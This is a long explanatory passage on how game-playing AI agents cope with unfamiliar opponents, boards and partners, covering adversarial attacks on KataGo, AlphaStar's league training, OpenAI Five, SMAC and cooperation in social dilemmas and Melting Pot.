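The comparison with people isn't entirely even, because the adversary trained over a huge number of games against an opponent that never changed, whereas a person would probably become suspicious after losing a few large rings. Wang and colleagues were searching for KataGo's worst performance, not measuring how it does against a typical stranger. But ordinary play probably wouldn't have revealed the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

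### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

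*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks with more of this training, along with two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might therefore be learning a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

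| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
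| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The exception was the gift attack. KataGo lets the attacker take two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with this rule and its input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

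The transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues point to self-play instead. A program that only plays opponents that judge positions as it does may never face one that punishes its mistakes. The researchers don't rule out that another kind of network would solve the problem.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. Learning to resist any one fixed attack also took little computing, and over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore protect a program fully. Tseng and colleagues also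 suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for its StarCraft program AlphaStar.

So far, though, the networks have mostly learned to handle the rings they were trained on. People handle different versions of the ring about equally easily, because they understand what the rings have in common. The newest network in the study dates from May 2024, so it is uncertain whether KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness.

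### A handicap match in 2026

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) says that Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

Shin had a two-stone head start, which the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 values at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and then played accurately to the end to protect his lead.

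Nothing in that account suggests a ring attack. The match is better evidence of the gap in ordinary playing strength, which two stones and a slower clock were enough to close. The best player in the world needed that help to win by normal means, whereas the expert using the ring attack could give KataGo nine stones and still win.

### Moving one square of the board

The board stayed the same in all these games. Tan and Motani tested what happens to an AlphaZero agent when the board changes, using a form of tic-tac-toe on a 7-by-7 grid with one square blocked by a brick. The first player wins by getting four in a row, and the second player wins if the board fills up first. The first player can always force a win, wherever the brick is.

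AlphaZero trained for two weeks with the brick in the centre. Playing first, it then won all 100 games against a strong conventional program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions by a hand-written formula. When the brick was moved one square diagonally, AlphaZero lost all 100. Increasing its search from 100 to 1,000 simulations per move did not change this.

A plain tree search, which had no neural network and so no training to become outdated, won 51 of 100 games against the same opponent in both layouts. AlphaZero's input showed where the brick was, but the brick had never moved in training, so nothing required the network to learn the brick's effect. The Atari agents had the same gap in their training when Blüml and colleagues changed the colour of the paddle.

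Tan and Motani also tested agents on all 49 brick positions, with ten games on each. Overall, the problem was less severe than the loss of all 100 games makes it look.

| Brick positions used in training | Games won, 100 simulations per move | Games won, 1,000 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 74% |
| 2 | 62% | 85% |
| 3 | 90% | 99% |

More search helped a great deal on average, though not in the first layout the researchers tried. Variety in training also helped, and surprisingly little was enough. An agent trained with three brick positions won nearly every game across all 49 positions when it could search more deeply.

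The game is tiny compared with Go, and the agent's network was small, so these percentages are weak evidence of how AlphaGo would have played on an altered board. But they do show that self-play and tree search alone don't prepare an agent for altered boards, since AlphaZero had learned to play perfectly in one layout without learning how a brick affects the game.

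## What did the StarCraft results show?

In 2019 AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II by playing people on the game's public server. Its opponents were new to it, as the professionals had been to AlphaGo, but it had trained on the maps. Because it played under anonymous accounts, people had little chance to study it for weaknesses.

### What StarCraft adds to Go

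In the usual competitive form of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, research and an army. A player loses the game when all of their buildings are destroyed. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

Unlike Go players, who take turns and see the whole board, StarCraft players act in real time and see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they have to send out scouts. For each action, a player chooses a type of order, any subset of units to carry it out, and a target. The *Nature* paper on AlphaStar, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), puts the number of possible choices at about 10²⁶ per step, compared with about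 250 moves in a Go position. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and building workers early may not help the player until much later.

No single strategy is best, because strategies tend to beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An army that easily defeats one opponent can lose badly to another that is no stronger overall.

### Learning from human games

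AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with properties such as position and health, and a coarse map of the terrain, so it doesn't have to interpret pixels. An LSTM lets the network keep track of what its scouts have seen.

The network first learned by imitation, predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. For most of these games it also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so it could learn many openings and play a particular one on request. Further training on 16,000 games won by much stronger players raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

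Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The method is related to A3C. During training, the critic also received as input what the opponent could see, which made its estimates more accurate, but the policy never had this information.

With such rare rewards, an agent is unlikely to discover a new strategy by accident. If it has learned to fight with ground units and tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, so training discourages it from trying again. Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept using the human games. They penalised the policy for drifting too far from the imitation network, and in some games they gave extra reward for following an opening taken from a human player. In smaller experiments on one map, agents trained with all of these aids reached an internal rating of 1,540, while those trained without any human data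 reached 149, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0. Human games were essential to this method in StarCraft, although AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without them.

### Why plain self-play can go in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only against the latest version of itself. If it favours rock, training moves it towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so the agent appears to improve, but it is no better against other opponents than when it started.

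In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against a mixture of all its past versions instead. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the past versions are one rock player and one paper player, then paper earns an average of 0.5 against them, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next version plays paper again. Scissors becomes the best choice only when there are more than twice as many paper players as rock players. Old versions stay in the mixture, so each new one changes it less, and the proportions gradually approach one third each, a mixture over which no opponent can gain an advantage.

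In a complex game, most of those old versions are too weak to teach the agent anything. AlphaStar's training therefore used *prioritised* fictitious self-play, which favours opponents that the agent struggles to beat. If agent A beats past player B in a fraction x(B) of games, the probability of choosing B as the next opponent is

P(B) = (1 − x(B))ᵖ / Σ (1 − x(C))ᵖ

The sum runs over all candidates C. A higher p concentrates training on the candidates that are hardest to beat. For example, if p is 2 and A beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. A then meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its next games.

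In the smaller experiments, agents trained with plain self-play had almost the same rating as agents trained with a mixture of self-play and prioritised opponents (1,519 versus 1,540), but they were more forgetful. Their win rate against the past version they found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

Vezhnevets and colleagues studied the same problem in a much smaller game, in which two players walk around a grid, collect rocks, papers and scissors, and then confront each other. Each player sees only a few squares, so a good player first checks which items are missing to work out what its rival has collected. Standard deep reinforcement learning agents explored too few strategies and did poorly against opponents they hadn't faced in training.

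### The league

AlphaStar trained in a "league" of agents with different jobs.

| Kind of agent | Number | Main opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents and all past players, especially the hardest | Beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | The current main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players, especially the hardest | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

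The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new player for others to train against. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 players. The system added a copy of a main exploiter once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. The exploiter then restarted from the imitation network to look for another weakness. Main agents kept learning throughout and played some of their games against opponents they could no longer beat.

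A main exploiter plays much the same role as the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo, and like that adversary, it can be a poor player in general. Unlike KataGo, which stayed fixed during the attack, AlphaStar's main agents could learn from their defeats. In the smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

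Vinyals and colleagues also searched the Protoss players' results for circles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about three million circles that included an exploiter and only about 200 containing only main agents. Exploiters appear in more circles partly because there are more of them, but the difference is so large that the main agents were probably making real progress.

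As a further check, the team trained 17 held-out opponents to follow particular human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents improved steadily against them. But these opponents used the same kind of network as the main agents and learned from the same human games, so they were more familiar than a real person would be.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

An earlier version of AlphaStar played two professionals in private in December 2018. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reports that it beat both Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. TLO normally played Zerg but had to play Protoss, because the agents had been trained only on games between two Protoss players on one map.

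DeepMind used a different agent for every game, so neither player could use what he had learned about one agent against the next. In January, MaNa won a live game against another new agent. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, says MaNa found a way to exploit an obvious failure in how the agent managed its units.

The live game doesn't show why this agent lost when the earlier ones had won. It had to move a camera around the map, as a person does, while the others had seen every visible unit at once. It had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa thinks these two handicaps were probably the main causes, but all the agents may have had the same weakness, which MaNa needed several games to find.

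### Was AlphaStar just faster?

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that it had won through better decisions. Many StarCraft players disagreed. People inflate their averages by pressing keys repeatedly or switching between groups of units without giving new orders. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

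Korzekwa compared five-second bursts of play in AlphaStar's games against MaNa and in 15 games between professionals. In battles, the professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute. AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, with precise orders and no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed. The sample was small, and he had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle, but the gap is wide enough to cast serious doubt on DeepMind's explanation.

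For the *Nature* study, DeepMind limited the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the game through a camera. In live games, it also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds before each action and waited another 370 milliseconds on average between observations. But one action could count as up to three on the game's own counter, according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), so a full burst could register as almost 800 actions per minute. In the public games Korzekwa examined, bursts peaked at only about 380 actions per minute, and those peaks came outside battles.

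TLO described the new conditions as very fair, but he had advised the team and was an author of the paper, so his opinion is not independent. The agent still had some advantages. For example, it could select any set of its units on the map at once, and it never had to aim a mouse.

### Results on the public ladder

The later AlphaStar could play all three races, using a separate network for each. It played on Battle.net, the game's official server, which matches players of similar strength and updates their ratings after each game. Players chose whether to take part in the experiment, but did not know when they were facing AlphaStar.

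| Version | Games per race | Rating | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | 3,699 on average | Above 84% |
| After 27 days in the league | 60 | Not listed here | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835 | Above 99.8% |

The final version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with every race. Up to about 180 of the roughly 90,000 active players it was compared with on the European server may have ranked higher. TLO's rating was 6,336, slightly above AlphaStar's rating with each of the three races. The ladder result therefore shows that AlphaStar was an extremely strong player, but not that it was clearly better than the best professionals.

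### What was new to AlphaStar on the ladder?

The final version of AlphaStar played 90 games against new opponents, who were more varied than a few invited professionals and used whatever strategies they liked. This is good evidence that AlphaStar could handle unfamiliar people playing normally.

AlphaStar was tested on maps it had trained on. Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test. The team did not retrain AlphaStar and used only the four maps that remained from the old set of seven, so the results don't show how it would have played on the new maps. The rules were also largely the same as in training. The human games AlphaStar learned to imitate came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, and the ladder games used 4.9.3. Some units may have changed slightly between these versions, but the study did not test the effect.

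Anonymity made AlphaStar's rating more realistic, but it prevented a test of how easily people could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure this directly. The two professional testers learned to beat the Capture the Flag agents by playing them repeatedly.

AlphaStar showed signs of similar weaknesses. In games that players believed were against AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it trap itself in its base with its own buildings and stick with failing tactics. MaNa said after the ladder test that he could still spot weaknesses. League training had made the agent robust enough to win most of its games, but an agent can do that and still have weaknesses a person could learn to exploit.

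### OpenAI Five played people who were trying to beat it

OpenAI gave the public more opportunity to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, its agent for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five "heroes" fight to destroy each other's base. Like AlphaStar, OpenAI Five had to handle hidden information and long games played in real time. It trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, without a league of exploiters.

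On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes and couldn't use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items the agent bought.

OpenAI (2019) tried to train the agent with up to 25 heroes, but the agent did not reach professional level with the added heroes in time. OpenAI also dropped the hero Lich after an update changed his abilities significantly. Irpan (2019), in *openai finals*, notes that strategies learned with so few heroes may not work in the full game.

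Days after the match, anyone could play the agent online as often as they liked over one long weekend. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Excluding 3,140 abandoned games that were counted as wins, its win rate was still 99.0%. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team accounted for ten of the 42 losses, and three others won three games in a row. The overall win rate doesn't show that a few teams had apparently found ways to beat the agent repeatedly.

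The public could also play on the agent's team. The agent had trained only with copies of itself as team-mates, but testers reported that it supported them well. OpenAI had expected playing with humans to need special training.

When Dota 2's rules changed, OpenAI kept training the same agent. It switched to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against OG. Its engineers had developed ways to transfer a trained network's skill to a modified game or a larger network design, and used them more than 20 times in ten months. This is evidence that old training can speed up new learning, but it isn't a zero-shot test, because the agent practised the new version before playing it in public.

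### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

Few research groups could afford to train an agent like AlphaStar, so many used a smaller benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). It has 14 battle scenarios and no bases or economy. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, sees only what is near that unit, and has to cooperate with the other agents against the game's built-in AI.

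By 2022 the best methods won almost every battle in most scenarios. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that the agents didn't need to react to what they saw, because each scenario always used the same units in the same starting positions, with little randomness afterwards. To test this, they trained new agents that received only their own identity and the number of steps since the battle began. Such agents can't see where any unit is, but they can learn a fixed series of moves for each unit, like the scripts that worked in the original Atari emulator.

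In several scenarios, these agents won as often as agents with normal vision. In others they won less often but still did well. They failed completely in only four of the 14, including one in which six units have to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

This doesn't prove that agents with normal vision ignored what they saw, so Ellis and colleagues also examined agents trained with QMIX, a leading method. They tried to predict these agents' value estimates from the step number alone. The average error was below 12% of the average estimate in all but one of the scenarios tested. The estimates evidently varied little from one battle to the next, so even a near-perfect score on SMAC was weak evidence of skill in responding to an opponent.

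SMACv2 randomizes unit types and starting positions for every battle. In some battles the teams start on opposite sides, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents. Units also have realistic sight and attack ranges. Agents without vision could not learn a good policy in any scenario. The leading methods won roughly half their battles when the teams were equal in size, and very few when 20 units faced 23.

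The new battles test more than whether an agent has memorised a script, but the same generator produces the training and test battles, with the same probability of each type of unit. They therefore have the same limits as the new maps in Capture the Flag.

### StarCraft in 2026

Much of the newest StarCraft research uses language models, which have broad knowledge before they start playing. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) adds a model that predicts the results of a proposed action, so the agent can revise the action before taking it. This raised win rates by 15 to 30 percentage points against three levels of the built-in AI.

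In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined a fast model that chooses actions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which makes longer-term plans. Without any training on StarCraft, the pair won both of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. It did much worse in small battles, winning only 7 of 105 on SMAC-Hard, a harder variant of SMAC. The researchers suggest this was partly because the units shared a plan but chose their targets separately.

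Other researchers ask a language model to write a program that then plays without the model's help. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) set no limit on how long the model could practise, then tested the finished program in 16 games on unseen maps with new random seeds. GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to face the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat, and they won 12, 16 and 16 games. Three more of its programs faced the hardest opponent, which does cheat, and won 16, 5 and 12. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won no games at that level.

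These tests include new maps, which AlphaStar's tests lacked. But the opponent was the same built-in AI that the model had practised against, and changing its difficulty could greatly affect the results. Programs written for the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat won at most one of six games against the hardest one that does. The best program written for the hardest opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels of difficulty.

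The built-in AI is also a much weaker opponent than a professional player, since AlphaStar's imitation network already beat its Elite level in 96% of games. Specialist programs written by people are harder to beat than the built-in AI. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models one hour to write a program to play the original StarCraft, with practice games during that time. GPT-6 Astra's programs were the best overall, but won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones.

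## What did agents in social dilemmas show, and can they deal with strangers?

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if they all do. DeepMind researchers began placing deep reinforcement learning agents in such situations in 2017. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) wanted to find out "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule". This line of work wasn't meant to beat people, so the term "human-level" does not apply to it.

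Training a group of agents together and watching how they treated each other made sense for that purpose. But an agent that does well with familiar partners can do badly with strangers. Researchers who tested this found that agents performed much worse with strangers in games where players have to coordinate.

### The payoffs in a social dilemma

In the simplest social dilemmas, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff S. The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

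1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
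| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here R is 3, P is 1, S is 0 and T is 4. The first three conditions hold because 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4. Greed and fear are both present, since 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Among other dilemmas, Chicken has only greed and Stag Hunt has only fear.

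In real dilemmas, people usually act over a long time, cooperate to varying degrees, and respond to what others seem to be doing, rather than making a single choice between cooperating and defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperation is a property of a whole policy. Researchers choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and the rest are neither. The policies then play full episodes against each other, and their average returns replace R, P, S and T. If these returns meet the four conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

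### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while after two hits. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

Each agent learned separately with its own small DQN and treated the other as part of the environment. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit kept the rival out for longer. When apples were very plentiful, the agents didn't learn to fight, because one agent couldn't collect them all.

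In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, with a bonus if both are close. The agents hunted together more often when the bonus or the distance was greater. Some met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited nearby for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues worked out the payoffs in Gathering by pairing trained policies and averaging their rewards. The peaceful policies came from training runs with plentiful apples, and the aggressive ones from runs with scarce apples and long removals. Most of the settings that met the four conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. The fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents take turns removing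 each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack could be a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, depending on its settings.

A payoff table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Agents with larger networks fought more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that larger networks made the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn, since aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone.

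These results come from simple learners in two small games. They show that scarcity can be enough to produce conflict between agents with no built-in hostility, but they are weak evidence about people. Leibo and colleagues say that the model covers only cooperation that arises by habit, not through conscious thought.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes two of the later games, which involve more players and shared resources. In Commons Harvest (following Pérolat and colleagues, 2017), a patch of apples stops growing back once someone takes the last one, so everyone has to show restraint. In Clean Up (studied by Hughes and colleagues, 2018), fruit grows only if the nearby river is clean. Cleaning it earns nothing, so each player would rather leave the job to others.

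### What familiar partners hide

When agents train together, each adapts to the others' habits. Suppose two agents often meet in a narrow corridor and have both learned to keep right. They never collide, but their score doesn't show whether either could cope with a partner who keeps left.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a simple way to measure this problem. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. The results form a grid, called a joint-policy correlation matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the pair's average total reward when player 1 from run i plays with player 2 from run j. Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal. The proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

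R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

where D̄ is the average on the diagonal and Ō is the average everywhere else. On a small laser-tag map, familiar pairs scored 30.44 and swapped pairs 20.03, so the loss was (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44, or 34.2%. These strangers were about as similar as strangers can be, since they had used the same learning method on the same map.

The table also includes a remedy that Lanctot and colleagues tested. They trained policies at ten levels, starting from one that acts at random. The policies at each level learned to play against a mixture of policies from that level and lower ones, so they met a wider range of behaviour than a single partner could provide.

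| Game | Standard, familiar pairs | Standard, swapped pairs | Loss | Remedy, familiar pairs | Remedy, swapped pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering, no beam | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | None |

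In laser tag, a player gains a point for tagging the other, who loses nothing. The lower totals therefore mean that swapped pairs made fewer tags overall, not that one player was beating the other. Totals fell more on larger maps, where agents saw less of what was happening.

In Gathering, swapped pairs did almost as well as familiar ones, but agents in this version couldn't knock a rival out of the game. They could largely ignore each other, so the result doesn't show how the fighting agents of Leibo and colleagues would have treated a stranger. The remedy nearly tripled the score of swapped pairs on the largest laser-tag map but slightly lowered that of familiar pairs. In Pathfind, where both agents have to reach their destinations, it lowered both scores by more than a tenth.

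### Unfamiliar rivals

Swapping partners between identical training runs is a mild test. Vezhnevets and colleagues used opponents with deliberately different habits in their game of collecting rocks, papers and scissors. They trained 12 agents, giving each a bonus of 10 points for every item of one type and a penalty of 5 for any other, which produced four specialists in each strategy. They kept these specialists out of the main training, in which six agents of the same design played each other.

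Standard agents did barely better than chance against the specialists, but they learned to beat them when trained against them directly. The agents had therefore done poorly mainly because they hadn't met such opponents before, not because the specialists were too strong.

Vezhnevets and colleagues' own agent, OPRE, did much better. During training, it uses information that the opponent would normally hide to learn a set of responses to different kinds of opponent. When it plays, it has to work out which response fits from its own view. OPRE won most of the confrontations it could have won with direct practice, though by smaller margins. It collected a cautious mixture of items, which is sensible against an equally skilled opponent but wasteful against one that only ever plays rock.

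### Why partners can be harder than rivals

AlphaGo and AlphaStar beat people they had never met, but other agents have trouble with strangers. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that competition makes strangers easier to deal with. For example, a move that guarantees an agent 3 points against a perfect rival might earn it 7 if the rival makes a mistake. But when an agent and its partner share the same reward, a move that would earn 8 if the partner replied correctly may earn only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

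KataGo's losses show that such a guarantee can fail in practice, but the argument still explains why ordinary human mistakes tend to help an agent competing against people and hurt one cooperating with them.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchens and split the data in half. They built a simple model of a human player by training a network on one half to predict each person's next action. They used the other half to build a second model as a test partner.

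Some agents trained only with copies of themselves or in a population of similar agents, while others trained with the first human model. The agents trained without human data did very well with each other but much worse with the test partner. The partner's limitations explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with that partner scored far higher.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall, doing better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than with the simulated partner, probably because real people can adapt. In one kitchen, players could learn to stay out of the way of an agent that always took the same route to the serving area.

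The agents' habits may explain what went wrong with human partners. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and waited there for soup while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one particular direction, and kept bumping into their partner until the human gave way.

Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that the human model was good practice only because it behaved more erratically. They also tested a planning program that recalculates the best joint plan after each move. It had no training partners to get used to, but still did badly with the simulated human because it planned for a perfect partner. They accept, however, that a wide enough range of training situations might recover most of the lost performance. Each agent was trained and tested in the same single kitchen, so only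 the partner was new.

Capture the Flag agents and OpenAI Five had played well with people despite never training with them. Carroll and colleagues point out that a very skilled agent can win a team game through its own ability, so winning doesn't prove that it coordinates well. In Overcooked, the two players depend on each other more closely.

Later researchers trained agents with more varied partners, but variety helps only if it covers the ways new partners will differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes. An agent trained with a pool of skilled partners learned to make onion soup. When its human partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and produced a worthless mixture. The training partners differed in how they made the highest-scoring soup, but none of them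 simply preferred tomatoes.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a better result for the agent CoMeDi, which trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, or ways of coordinating. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher on average with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner. The evidence is weak, with 25 people and a p-value of 0.045, but it suggests agents can learn to work with strangers when their training partners differ in useful ways.

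### Melting Pot

Each of these studies used its own games and its own strangers. Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, was designed as a common test. It separates a multiplayer game into a substrate, which is the map, objects and rules, and a background population of trained players, or bots:

substrate + background population = scenario

Researchers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the bots only in the test, where they can't train further. The score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the bots' rewards. There are three kinds of scenario.

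| Mode | Players | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly the agents under test, with a few bots | See whether the group's way of cooperating survives a few strangers |
| Visitor | Mostly bots, with a few of the agents under test | See whether a newcomer can fit in with local customs |
| Universalisation | Copies of one agent under test | See what happens if everyone behaves the same way |

The universalisation mode groups copies of a single agent, with no strangers, and can reveal agents that depend on others to do part of the work. In a game about keeping chemical reactions going, OPRE agents did well as a group, but copies of a single agent did badly, apparently because some agents had learned only one part of the job.

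The first version had about 85 scenarios on 21 substrates, for two to 16 players. The designers used reinforcement learning to train bots with particular habits, and sometimes combined several learned behaviours with a short program. This took far less work than building a new game for every test would have. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans the river only if other players are cleaning it.

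Leibo and colleagues tested A3C, OPRE and a newer method called V-MPO after a billion steps of training. They also trained "prosocial" versions of all three, in which the players shared their rewards equally. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In Stag Hunt, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well as the selfish ones in training, but their scores fell closer to those of random play when they met the bots. They had practised only with cooperators, so bots that defected could exploit them. Clean Up was an exception, because only prosocial agents learned to play it significantly better than at random.

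Playing with strangers only partly explains the lower scores. When everyone shares the reward, an agent has more trouble telling which of its actions earned it, and may learn to let others do the work. The score also leaves out what the bots earn, so an agent that shares generously with a selfish bot gets a low score even though the bot does well. Bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents. In the cooking games, which resemble Overcooked, no agent learned to beat random play even in training, so the test scores there don't show how agents handle strangers.

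Varying the players that agents practise with is one way to prepare them for the bots. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, note that agents trained together improve at the same pace, so they rarely meet anyone much better or worse than themselves. Their method saves past policies, sorts them by score and sometimes fills a training game with a random selection of them. They report average gains of up to 402% in Melting Pot scenarios. AlphaStar also used past players in training, but *RPM* aims to help agents cope with all kinds of co-players, not only beat rivals.

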